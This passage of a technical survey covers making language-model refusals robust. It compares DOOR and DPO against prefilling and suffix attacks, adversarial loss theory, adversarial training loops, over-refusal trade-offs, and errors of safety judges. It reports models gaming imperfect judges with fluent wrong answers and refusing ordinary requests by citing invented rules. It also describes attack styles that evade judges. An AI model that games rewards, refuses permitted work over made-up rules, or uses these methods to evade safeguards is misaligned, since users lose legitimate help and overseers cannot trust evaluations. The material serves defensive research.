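The first term is the recovery training that Qi and colleagues used to counter shallow alignment. The second, negative preference optimization, lowers the probability of a harmful answer relative to the reference model. Its gradient shrinks as that probability falls.

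Zhao and colleagues justify the split by comparing gradients. In DPO, the same factor multiplies the push toward the refusal and the push away from the harmful answer, and it shrinks as training widens the gap between their log probabilities. With the paper's β of 0.5, the factor for Model A in the first example has fallen from 0.5 to 0.12, so the push toward the refusal has about a quarter of its initial weight, although the refusal's probability is only 0.05. In DOOR, the push on the refusal's log probability keeps its full weight however unlikely the harmful answer becomes.

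Displacement can still occur during DOOR training. Without a harmful opening, the change from the reference model to Model A would lower the DOOR loss from 5.08 to 3.38, because the harmful answer's term falls by more than the refusal's term rises. But neither term can be negative, so a total loss of 0.1 means that the refusal has a probability of at least 90 percent in that context, which no value of the DPO loss can guarantee.

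They trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B on unsafe prompts from two collections. An aligned model supplied the refusals and a jailbroken copy supplied the harmful answers, and ordinary instruction data helped preserve other abilities. A variant, W-DOOR, gives more weight to refusal tokens that a DPO-trained model favors more than the reference model does, such as "cannot". The results for Llama-3-8B were:

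| Test | Original | Recovery training | DPO | DOOR | W-DOOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilled harmful opening, attack success | 54.7% | 7.1% | 21.0% | 5.5% | 3.4% |
| Optimized suffix, attack success | 30.7% | 14.3% | 13.3% | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| Optimized readable prompt, attack success | 19.8% | 13.6% | 13.8% | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| Conversation over several turns, attack success | 52.1% | 51.1% | 52.1% | 48.9% | 44.7% |
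| XSTest, refusal rate on harmless prompts | 40.9% | 39.6% | 45.6% | 40.7% | 44.0% |

DOOR outperformed DPO in every row. Most of its advantage under prefilling comes from the recovery term, since recovery training alone lowered attack success to 7.1 percent. Unlearning made a clearer difference against optimized suffixes, where it cut attack success from 14.3 to 9.3 percent. On Gemma-2-2B, recovery training and DOOR had almost equal attack success under prefilling, at 1.0 and 0.9 percent.

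Zhao and colleagues also measured the probability of the written refusals after a harmful opening. DPO made the refusal tokens less likely than they were in the original model, so displacement occurred in the context where a refusal matters most. The methods with a direct loss on refusals made those tokens much more likely, and the researchers attribute the difference in robustness to this gap.

Attacks spread over several turns still succeeded about half the time against DOOR. Zhao and colleagues suggest this may be because the training data lacked long conversations. Against representation rerouting, a competing method that changes the model's internal representations, these attacks succeeded 21.3 percent of the time, but prefilling attacks succeeded 33.8 percent of the time.

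## Average inputs and worst-case inputs

Most of the guarantees so far are averages over prompts from a fixed distribution, but an attacker chooses the prompt after training. Suppose every dangerous request has 10,000 possible wordings and a model complies with exactly one wording of each. The model makes the wrong decision on 0.01 percent of randomly chosen wordings, but an attacker who can find the bad wording for each request succeeds every time.

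The adversarial 0-1 loss expresses this stricter goal. It is 1 if any allowed change to the input makes the decision wrong, and 0 otherwise. In the theory, an input x is a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image, and an attacker can move it by at most a distance ε. Let f(x′) be the model's score at x′, where a positive score means "refuse", and let y be +1 if the label is "refuse" and −1 if it is "comply". Adversarial training usually minimizes the average of the surrogate

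largest value of φ(y × f(x′)) over all x′ within ε of x

A loss φ is adversarially consistent if, for every data distribution, driving the average adversarial φ-loss to its lowest value also drives the average adversarial 0-1 loss to its lowest value.

### Inputs with a common neighbor

Without an attacker, calibration at each input is enough for consistency, because a model that can represent any function can set its score at each input independently. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, explain that calibration no longer guarantees consistency once an attacker can change the inputs. The loss at one input then depends on the scores at nearby inputs, which also affect the loss at other inputs.

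For example, suppose input A always has the label "refuse", input B always has the label "comply", and both are equally common. A third input, M, is within ε of both. The model could bring the loss on A near zero by giving a high score to every input within ε of A, or the loss on B near zero by giving a very negative score to every input within ε of B. It can't do both, because M has only one score. If the attacker moves both inputs to M, the model's decision there is wrong for one of them, so the adversarial error is at least 50 percent and the adversarial log loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.693.

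This difficulty misled Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), who first stated that a calibrated loss is always consistent in this setting. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021) gave a counterexample in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, and Bao and colleagues withdrew the statement in a corrigendum.

### Scores near zero

A model that gives every input a score of 0 reaches the lowest adversarial log loss in the example, 0.693. If a score of 0 counts as "comply", the model is wrong only on A, and its 50 percent error is the lowest possible.

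Suppose the model gives M a score of 0.01 and everything else a score of −0.01. It complies with A when the attacker does not interfere, and it refuses B when the attacker moves B to M. Its adversarial error is 100 percent, yet its adversarial log loss is ln(1 + e^0.01) = 0.698, only 0.005 above the minimum. With scores of 0.0001 and −0.0001, the excess loss falls to 0.00005 and the error stays at 100 percent.

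Ordinary calibration doesn't constrain the sign of a classifier's score when both labels are equally likely, so the sign can change between nearby inputs. An attacker can then pick a nearby input where the sign is wrong for the example's label.

The example works for any convex loss. If φ is convex, the average of φ(α) and φ(−α) is at least φ(0), so a score of zero always minimizes the average loss when labels are evenly split. Meunier and colleagues proved that no convex loss is calibrated or consistent for the adversarial 0-1 loss, which rules out log loss and hinge loss. The sigmoid loss isn't convex but fails too, because its average over evenly split labels is the same at every score.

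Bao and colleagues proved the negative result on calibration for linear models and illustrated it with a small dataset. They fitted one linear classifier with a version of the hinge loss and another with a nonconvex loss that is calibrated for attacks. The hinge classifier made fewer ordinary errors, but an attacker could push 10.4 percent of the inputs across its decision boundary, compared with 1.2 percent for the other classifier.

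### The ρ-margin loss

Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, found the exact condition for adversarial consistency. For continuous losses that never rise with the score and fall to zero at high scores, it is

lowest value of ½φ(α) + ½φ(−α) over all α < φ(0)

If some nonzero score has a lower loss than a score of zero when the labels are evenly split, then the best scores stay at least a fixed distance from zero for every label share. A nearly optimal model therefore can't rely on tiny scores that change sign.

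The ρ-margin loss meets the condition:

φ(α) = min(1, max(0, 1 − α/ρ))

The ρ-margin loss is 1 for every wrong decision. For correct decisions, it falls linearly to 0 as the size of the score rises from 0 to ρ, and stays at 0 for larger scores. When labels are evenly split, the average loss is 1 at a score of 0 and 0.5 at a score of ρ. With ρ = 1, the model with scores of 0.01 and −0.01 has an adversarial loss of 1, while a model that gives every input a score of −1 has a loss of 0.5. The first model's excess loss now equals its excess error.

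More generally, Frank and Niles-Weed prove that the excess adversarial error is at most the excess adversarial ρ-margin loss. The bound follows by subtraction, because the ρ-margin loss is never below the 0-1 loss and the two have the same lowest attainable average. The ρ-margin loss is harder to optimize, though, because it is flat at negative scores, so an input that the model gets clearly wrong contributes no gradient. A sigmoid loss shifted to the right, 1/(1 + e^(α−τ)) with τ above zero, also meets the condition and has a nonzero slope everywhere, although the slope is tiny far from τ.

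These results assume that the model can be any function. Awasthi and colleagues prove that for restricted families, including linear models, no continuous surrogate is consistent without assumptions about the data. The ρ-margin loss is consistent for several families under extra conditions, chiefly that some model in the family reaches the surrogate's minimum. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) gives bounds for the ρ-margin loss with linear models and with networks that have one hidden layer. These bounds include minimizability gaps, so they can hold even when the surrogate is not consistent. The paper also proves that convex losses have no useful bound of this type for most families used in practice.

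### When log loss still works

The failures of log loss occur only with particular data distributions. For more favorable distributions, *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) limits how much excess adversarial classification error can accompany a given excess adversarial loss.

The simplest case is a distribution in which "refuse" inputs and "comply" inputs are more than 2ε apart. An attacker then cannot move two inputs with different labels to the same point, so an adversarial error of zero is possible. As in the ordinary case, the adversarial error is at most the adversarial log loss divided by ln 2, so a loss of 0.01 means an error of at most 1.4 percent.

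When some error is unavoidable, the bound depends on how much the labels still agree after the strongest attack. If at least 75 percent of them agree at every point the attacker moves inputs to, Frank's bound for log loss limits the excess adversarial error to about 20 times the excess adversarial loss. An excess loss of 0.001 then allows up to 2 extra errors per 100 inputs. If only 55 percent agree, the factor is about 520, and the same excess loss allows up to 52 extra errors.

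An attack can make labels ambiguous even when they are clear in the original data. The labels at A and B are certain, but the attacker can move both inputs to M, where the labels are evenly split. Frank's most general bound covers log loss and other convex losses whenever the best robust decision rule is essentially unique, which means that some strongest attack leaves no evenly split inputs. In one example, each label's inputs follow a bell curve, and the strongest attack moves each curve toward the other by ε. The bound weakens as the curves get closer and fails once the attacker can make them coincide.

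### From small changes to rewritten requests

The simplest bound doesn't depend on the distance between inputs, so it applies even though rewording a request isn't a small numerical change. A model's response is more than one yes-or-no score, but suppose a refusal token determines the decision, and fix any set of allowed wordings for each request. If the log loss on that token at each dangerous request's worst wording averages 0.1, then under greedy decoding the model answers some allowed wording for at most about 14 percent of those requests. For a complete written refusal, the bound 1 − e^(−loss) holds at every wording if the loss is measured at the worst one.

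Both statements require the true maximum loss. A search returns only the highest loss it has found, which may be far below the true maximum, so a low result doesn't guarantee that the loss is also low for wordings the search didn't try.

The example with A, B and M also holds if people can rewrite a harmful request and a harmless one into the same text. The characterization of consistent losses so far applies to rewritten text only by analogy. Frank and Niles-Weed expect their proof to extend to other kinds of changes for which certain existence and minimax theorems hold, but they don't establish these theorems for rewritten text. Tests of attack success also don't show whether a refusal model fails because its scores are close to zero or because it is confidently wrong on unfamiliar prompts. The theory is therefore a reason to distrust a low average loss, but it doesn't yet justify replacing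 log loss with the ρ-margin loss in refusal training.

### A loop of two surrogates

Adversarial training of refusals alternates between searching for hard inputs and training the model to refuse them, and each step optimizes a surrogate. The search typically uses the likelihood of a fixed harmful response, so it has the weaknesses of any target string. The training step uses the likelihood of a written refusal. If the search misses a kind of failure, training never includes examples of it, and the training loss can approach zero while the failure remains.

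*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) compares versions of such a loop, which searches for harmful changes to a model's internal activations. A version without the search had the lowest training loss and reached it fastest. But on the complete set of changes, its loss on refusals was much higher than that of the best versions, and its responses were more harmful. Training on a single change per round helped only partly. Versions that trained on several dissimilar changes were much more robust, and one with just 64 dissimilar directions did as well as the full method.

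The search for hard inputs also has to continue as the model changes. *MixAT* (2025) trains models on paraphrased harmful requests with perturbed embeddings. At least one attack succeeded on 52.5 percent of harmful requests to Llama-3-8B when all the hard inputs were generated in advance from the original model, and on 25 percent when new ones were generated during training.

Some failures lie outside the search. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* points out that a model that always opens with a refusal appears safe in ordinary tests, so adversarial training can fail to test whether it would recover from a harmful opening. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) replaces the fixed search with a second language model that learns to attack the first. This attacker can adapt, but a KL penalty keeps it close to its starting point, which limits how unusual its prompts can become.

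Hu and colleagues separate two sources of error in the loop. The search may work poorly around each training request, or the training requests may cover too little of what people write. They attribute failures on simple rewordings, such as a request in the past tense, to poor coverage. To improve coverage, they use a diffusion language model, which can generate a prompt to fit a given response. They start from harmful responses, generate many prompts for each, and then search for a perturbation of each prompt's embeddings.

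They also prove that if the generated prompts differ from the real ones by an average total variation distance of ε, the average worst-case loss differs by at most 2Mε, where M is the largest possible loss. For a 0-1 loss and a distance of 0.1, the gap is at most 0.2. But their training loss has no upper limit, so the theorem doesn't directly cover it, and nobody knows how far the generated prompts are from real ones. The bound also covers only the worst loss in the neighborhood of each natural prompt, averaged over those prompts.

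### Robustness to unfamiliar attacks

*MixAT* tested several training methods on 40 harmful requests with six kinds of attack, and also made each request directly. Its results for the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr show how much robustness depends on the inputs used in training:

| Hard inputs used in training | Success of optimized suffixes | Success of paraphrases | Success of at least one attack |
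|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Optimized suffixes | 0% | 65% | 77.5% |
| Paraphrases | 55% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| Disturbed embeddings | 12.5% | 25% | 67.5% |
| Paraphrases with disturbed embeddings | 12.5% | 0% | 15% |

Training on only suffixes or only paraphrases nearly eliminated the matching attack, but the other attack still succeeded more than half the time. The model trained on the combination had by far the smallest share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded, and three kinds of attack absent from its training never succeeded against it. It was still weaker against suffixes than the model trained only on them. But with only 40 requests, a measured rate of 15 percent is compatible with a true rate between about 7 and 29 percent.

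Hu and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B on 100 harmful behaviors with five kinds of attack, one of which used prompts generated from harmful responses. A response counted as harmful if an automatic judge scored it above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | Highest success among the other four attacks | Success of generated prompts | Success of at least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 98% | 100% |
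| Disturbed embeddings | 13% | 88% | 88% |
| *MixAT* with added suffixes | 4% | 77% | 77% |
| Generated prompts only | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| Generated prompts with disturbed embeddings | 8% | 32% | 36% |

In *MixAT*'s own tests, the version with added suffixes had a worst-case success rate of 15 percent on this model. The two studies used different requests and attack settings, but almost all of the difference comes from the generated prompts, which the earlier tests did not include. The worst case over a list of attacks is only a lower bound on the true worst case.

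The same caution applies to the 36 percent, because Hu and colleagues trained on prompts from the same kind of generator as the attack on which their method gained most. On the other four attacks, it did about as well as training on disturbed embeddings alone. The generated prompts' success rate fell from 54 to 22 percent as the number of training prompts per behavior rose from 1 to 16, which is good evidence that covering more natural prompts helps. The results are weaker evidence of robustness to a new kind of attack.

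*Antares-Smaug* (2026) gives a more direct test by using held-out attacks, though it examines malicious text injected into a model's input, a different problem from refusing harmful requests. Fine-tuning on four families of attack cut the success rate of new attacks written as sentences from 33.4 to 3.4 percent. The success rate of held-out attacks that used unusual characters or floods of text fell only from 25.4 to 20.2 percent. Training on one family alone raised the success rate of the held-out floods by 6.2 percentage points.

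Developers can't list every kind of attack in advance. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, regularly misses failures before release.

### Needless refusals

A model trained only on harmful requests can easily succeed by refusing everything. In *CHASE* (2026), a defender model gets a reward of 0 for complying with a harmful prompt and at least 0.55 for any refusal. The training includes no harmless prompts, and the reward does not discourage needless refusals. The method relies on the model's frozen original weights to preserve helpfulness.

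The methods that do train on harmless conversations also make models refuse more harmless requests. On the 250 harmless requests in XSTest, *MixAT* lowered the share that Llama-3-8B answered from 98 to 40 percent. Hu and colleagues report a smaller drop for their method, from 66 to 46 percent. The two drops are not comparable because Hu and colleagues' undefended model started much lower, but both methods produce a model that refuses more than half of the harmless requests.

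The example with A, B and M suggests one reason. If training teaches the model to refuse every rewording of the harmful request A, the model must also refuse M, even when M is an ordinary way to phrase the harmless request B. A better search would find more texts like M, and training on them could increase needless refusals unless the training data also contain harmless requests close to the harmful ones.

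The trade-off depends on the settings, however. Hu and colleagues varied the number of search steps and the weight of the term that keeps the model close to its original behavior. At settings where their model answered nearly as many harmless requests as the original model, it was still about as robust to generated prompts as the earlier methods.

A high refusal rate doesn't indicate robustness either. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compares 21 models and finds a correlation of −0.032 between needless refusals and harmful compliance. One model, Airavata, needlessly refused 40.7 percent of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7 percent of harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B was below 1 percent on both measures. With only 21 models, this result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.46 and 0.41. The models also differ in much more than their refusal training,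 so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if a developer trained one model to refuse more.

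## Optimizing judged outcomes instead of target text

A developer or tester can let the model write its own responses, have a judge decide whether each one shows the behavior, and optimize the average verdict. This way, nobody has to choose a target text to score. But rare behaviors require sampling many responses, and the result depends on the judge.

### The expected verdict

Let v(y) be the judge's verdict on the response y, a number from 0 to 1. The expected verdict on a prompt x is

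J(x) = sum of p(y | x) × v(y) over all responses y

If the judge gives 1 to every response that shows behavior B and 0 to all others, J is exactly P(B | x). Geisler and colleagues point out that the equality also holds for a judge that gives probabilities, provided they are calibrated. For example, 70 percent of the responses that get a score of 0.7 must show the behavior.

In the earlier two-prompt example, the loss on a target string favored the prompt with a 3 percent chance of harmful help over the one with a 50.1 percent chance. An accurate judge's expected verdicts, 0.03 and 0.501, rank the prompts correctly. The objective therefore meets the requirement of Tramèr and colleagues that a better value always means a stronger attack. In refusal training, the judge gives 1 to safe responses, so J is the probability that the model responds safely in any wording.

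### How the verdict relates to likelihood

A verdict has no useful gradient, but the probabilities in the sum do. The derivative of p is p times the derivative of ln p, so

∇J = sum of p(y | x) × v(y) × ∇ ln p(y | x)

Dividing both sides by J gives

∇ ln J = sum of q(y) × ∇ ln p(y | x), where q(y) = p(y | x) × v(y) / J

The weights q(y) add up to 1, so they form a distribution. The gradient of the log expected verdict is therefore the average gradient of the ordinary log likelihood over responses drawn from q. For a yes-or-no judge, q is the distribution of the model's responses given that the judge accepts them, as *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) derives from Bayes' rule. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* proves the gradient identity for yes-or-no verdicts, and the derivation above extends it to graded ones. The derivation assumes that the verdict on a given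 response stays the same when the model's weights or the prompt change.

Raising the likelihood of text therefore moves the model toward better verdicts if the texts are the model's own responses, sampled in proportion to their probability under the model times their verdict. This sampling distribution, q, changes as the model changes, so the texts must be resampled during training.

The example in which training on refusal A led to more unwanted help shows the difference. At the start, the derivative of each objective with respect to a response's score is the weight that the objective gives the response minus its current probability:

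| Response | Probability | q | Derivative of ln J | Derivative of the log likelihood of refusal A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal A | 0.50 | 0.625 | +0.125 | +0.50 |
| Refusal B | 0.30 | 0.375 | +0.075 | −0.30 |
| Partial help | 0.15 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Full help | 0.05 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Both objectives push equally hard against the two kinds of help. The fixed target also pushes strongly from refusal B to refusal A, which changes the wording but not the behavior. Because the weights are shared, that extra push can also affect partly helpful answers.

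Using a fixed target replaces q with a distribution that always produces the same text. Geisler and colleagues therefore describe the usual target-string objective as a biased estimate of the expected verdict. The bias can be large when the target is a compliant opening. Responses that start with this opening and then turn harmless have zero probability under q, but an objective that scores only the opening rewards them fully.

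### Average verdict or log verdict

Standard reinforcement learning maximizes the average of J over prompts. Maximizing the average of ln J instead multiplies each prompt's gradient by 1/J. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this gives more weight to prompts where success is rare. The factor is about 1.1 when the wanted behavior has a probability of 0.9, and 1,000 when it has a probability of 0.001.

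The factor is smaller when the number of samples is limited. The basic estimator in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* averages the log-likelihood gradient over the accepted responses and is zero if there are none. With N samples per prompt, the factor is on average (1 − (1 − J)^N)/J. For J = 0.001 and 100 samples, this is about 95 instead of 1,000. Drawing more samples therefore moves the objective itself closer to ln J, whereas in standard reinforcement learning it only reduces noise.

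On mathematics problems with a perfect checker, the new method was up to 20 times as efficient as GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, at turning repeated attempts into correct answers. For safety, a developer who wants the lowest overall rate of harmful help can optimize the average of J directly. The logarithm suits a developer who is more concerned about the few prompts on which the model almost never responds safely.

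### What a low success rate means

Geisler and colleagues found that measured robustness depended greatly on the attack's objective. Success against one defense rose from 2 to 50 percent when the attack optimized judged outcomes instead of a fixed target, so the 2 percent reflected the objective as well as the defense. Testers who report a low success rate should say which objective produced it, and should compare defenses under more than one objective. Geisler and colleagues also expect developers to prioritize suppressing the popular target strings. A defense developed that way would look strongest in tests that use those strings.

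### The cost of rare behaviors

If a behavior has a probability of 1 in 10,000 on a prompt, then 1,000 samples contain at least one instance with probability

1 − 0.9999^1000 = 9.5%

If a behavior occurs on average once in 10,000 samples, a set of 1,000 samples has a 90.5 percent chance of containing no instance and so providing no signal. It takes about 30,000 samples to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one instance, and about a million to estimate the rate with a standard error of a tenth of its value.

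Refusal training has the same difficulty when failures become rare, which is one reason why gradients late in a response can become so weak.

Extrapolation can replace some of the measurement. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability that each test prompt elicits a given behavior, then fit a curve to the ten highest values. In their model, the negative logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the highest probability is one in a million among 100 prompts and one in 10,000 among 1,000 prompts. The negative logarithm has then fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Two more reductions by a third give a highest probability of about 0.2 percent among 10,000 prompts and 1.7 percent among 100,000.

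When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were accurate to within a factor of ten. Most of these experiments used probabilities of fixed text. In a smaller test, they sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 prompts and checked them for a keyword. Their forecasts of the highest probability of the keyword appearing were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, but the test required at least a million responses. All the forecasts assume that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, so they don't cover an attacker who adapts to the model.

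Scholten and colleagues evaluated the distribution of outputs on fixed prompts, without extrapolating to new ones. For three open models, the average toxicity of 1,024 sampled responses to a harmful request was higher than greedy decoding suggested. For a model trained to forget the Harry Potter books, the upper bound on the probability of a leak exceeded 10 percent on 38 percent of the questions, although greedy decoding had suggested that the knowledge was gone.

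*Leak@k* argues that an average over single responses still doesn't measure what a user can obtain by asking repeatedly. If each response has a 1 percent chance of leaking a fact, a user who asks 100 times has a 63 percent chance of getting it. The target loss should therefore account for the number of attempts.

### The judge as a new surrogate

Real judges make mistakes, so the expected verdict is a surrogate too. Suppose 0.1 percent of a model's responses are harmful, and the judge detects 90 percent of them but also flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 responses:

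| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All responses | 100 | 99,900 |
| Flagged by the judge | 90 | 999 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged responses, or about 8 percent, are harmful. The measured rate is 1.09 percent, eleven times the true rate.

If these error rates were the same for every kind of response, the expected verdict would be

J = 0.01 + 0.89 × P(B)

This rises whenever P(B) rises, so the judge would still rank models and prompts correctly. The false alarms would mainly add noise, because about 92 percent of the weight in q would be on harmless responses, whose contributions to the gradient would cancel only on average.

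Errors that depend on the style of a response are more harmful. Suppose the judge wrongly flags half of the harmless responses in a particular style. Shifting 10 percent of the responses from ordinary harmless text to that style raises J by 4.9 percentage points, while raising the true rate of harm tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 percent, raises J by only 0.8. An attack that maximizes J would therefore gain far more from the style than from real harm. Likewise, a model in safety training can score better by adopting a style in which the judge misses harm.

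The expected verdict differs from the true probability by at most the judge's error rate on the model's current responses. Optimization changes those responses, so an error rate measured beforehand may no longer bound the difference.

### Measured errors of safety judges

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested four safety judges on 100 responses with human labels, half of them harmful. They then had a language model rewrite the responses in the style of a story. New human labels agreed completely with the old ones, but some of the judges missed many more harmful responses:

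| Judge | Harmless responses flagged | Harmful responses missed | Harmful responses missed in story style |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 22% | 12% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 10% | 50% | 70% |
| LLaMA Guard | 12% | 4% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 12% | 2% | 12% |

A single response changes these rates by 2 percentage points, so the smallest differences mean little. The increases of 10 to 24 points for three of the judges are harder to dismiss, especially since nobody designed the new style to fool them.

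Judges also differ in which kind of error they make more often. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), a judge missed 26 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 10 harmless ones in a sample of 270. Its precision, the share of flagged responses that were actually harmful, was 94.4 percent. These figures imply about 70 percent of the sample was harmful. If only 0.1 percent of responses were harmful, a judge with the same error rates would have a precision below 1 percent.

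The judge in *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on refusals by models that process audio, made the opposite kind of error. Among 500 responses, it missed 3 harmful ones and flagged 43 safe ones as harmful. All 43 began with a clear refusal, then gave related but harmless content, such as advice on prevention.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested how well judges identify harmful responses to attacks. One judge first selected 6,642 responses as harmful, but human labelers agreed with it on only 1,437 (22 percent). On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, other judges had overall accuracies of about 51 to 59 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. On several behaviors, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

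This test is harder than ordinary use because the selection left out the many plain refusals that the first judge had correctly left unflagged. The near-chance accuracy therefore applies to the flagged responses, not to all the responses a judge would normally see. But the flagged responses determine an attack's success rate. Multiplying each attack's success rate by the judge's precision changed the ranking of attacks. In one comparison, a method that keeps sampling until the judge flags a response fell from first place to last.

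The study also found that optimizing attacks further left human-rated harmfulness about the same. These attacks included Geisler and colleagues' judged-outcome method, so judge errors may account for part of the rise from 2 to 50 percent. The study didn't test the defense in question, but it describes the defense as making models produce meaningless text, which could make judging even less reliable. The defense's actual strength may lie between what the low success rate under a fixed target and the high rate under a judge suggest.

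It recommends collecting several flagged responses for each behavior instead of stopping at the first. If 22 percent of flagged responses are really harmful and the errors are independent, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one of ten is harmful. Errors on similar responses probably aren't independent, so people still need to check the responses.

### Models trained to satisfy a judge

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used grade-school mathematics problems, for which correct answers are known, to measure what happens when a model trains against an imperfect judge. The judge received each problem and the model's solution but not the correct answer. The results for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, after 150 training steps, depended heavily on the judge:

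| Judge | Solutions accepted, before and after | Solutions correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

During training, the share of wrong solutions that the 3-billion-parameter judge accepted rose from 27 to 86 percent. These solutions were often fluent, with a small mistake. In one, every step was correct except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

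Wang repeated the training with rewards based on the correct answers. This raised the accuracy of a model with 1.5 billion parameters by 5.4 percentage points, and no judge gave that model a comparable average gain. The smaller model showed no clear gain even with correct rewards, so its failure to improve isn't evidence against the judges, but its large losses under the weaker judges are. Across 12 pairs of model and judge, judges that were better at telling right from wrong solutions before training accepted fewer wrong ones by the end. Even so, the strongest judges in the main tests ended up accepting about half of the wrong solutions.

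A stronger judge used only for evaluation can miss the problem. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained with some judges learned to refuse ordinary requests by citing invented rules, and that the stronger judge also rated these refusals highly. A high rating from a judge is therefore weak evidence that a refusal was appropriate.

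### Rewarding safe responses

OpenAI used judged outcomes to train GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a reward that multiplies two scores between 0 and 1:

reward = helpfulness × safety

A response that clearly violates the safety policy gets a reward of 0, however useful it is. The helpfulness score also counts indirect help, such as safe alternatives. If a bare refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and a refusal with useful alternatives scores 0.6, and both are completely safe, the second gets six times the reward. The training therefore doesn't require the model to refuse, or to use particular wording when it does.

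They compared this with refusal-oriented training in two models otherwise matched in architecture, training data and amount of safety training. Human reviewers read responses to 2,000 prompts related to illicit behavior and rated 90 percent of the new model's responses as safe, compared with 87 percent of the refusal-trained model's. The reviewers found the new model more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30 percent. The new model's share of clearly unsafe responses was a third lower. In automatic tests, the new model was safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, but slightly less safe on openly malicious requests about illicit behavior.

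The refusal-oriented model was also trained with reinforcement learning, using a reward for correct refusals. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of judging a response's content instead of the decision to refuse, but it doesn't isolate the effect of replacing written refusals with judged outcomes. The method also needs a judge that can distinguish harmful detail from safe advice. The judge in *SARSteer* would have penalized many refusals that offer safe alternatives, even though this reward should encourage such responses.

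*Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) made the more direct comparison. It used the safety dataset STAR-1 to train reasoning models, either by having them imitate the dataset's written responses or by rewarding their own responses for safety. Imitation raised the average safety score of a model derived from DeepSeek-R1 by 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, but raised that of IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny by only 0.02. Granite started with a higher score, so it had less room to improve, but it still finished behind the DeepSeek-derived model. Across the model families tested, rewards gave larger and more consistent safety gains and preserved reasoning ability better. For the DeepSeek-derived model, rewards improved both safety and accuracy on competition mathematics, while imitation improved safety and left accuracy about the same.

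Jia and colleagues suggest that imitation worked better for the DeepSeek-derived model because DeepSeek-R1 had written the responses in STAR-1. Token probabilities support this, since that model assigned higher probabilities than Granite did to the least predictable parts of the text. This could matter because of the gradient identity. Written safe responses that resemble a model's own are closer to the distribution q, so raising their likelihood is closer to raising the probability of safe behavior. The results are only indirect evidence for this explanation, because the two models also differ in architecture and earlier training. Automatic judges scored both safety tests, so the measured advantage of rewards also depends on how accurately those judges identify harm.
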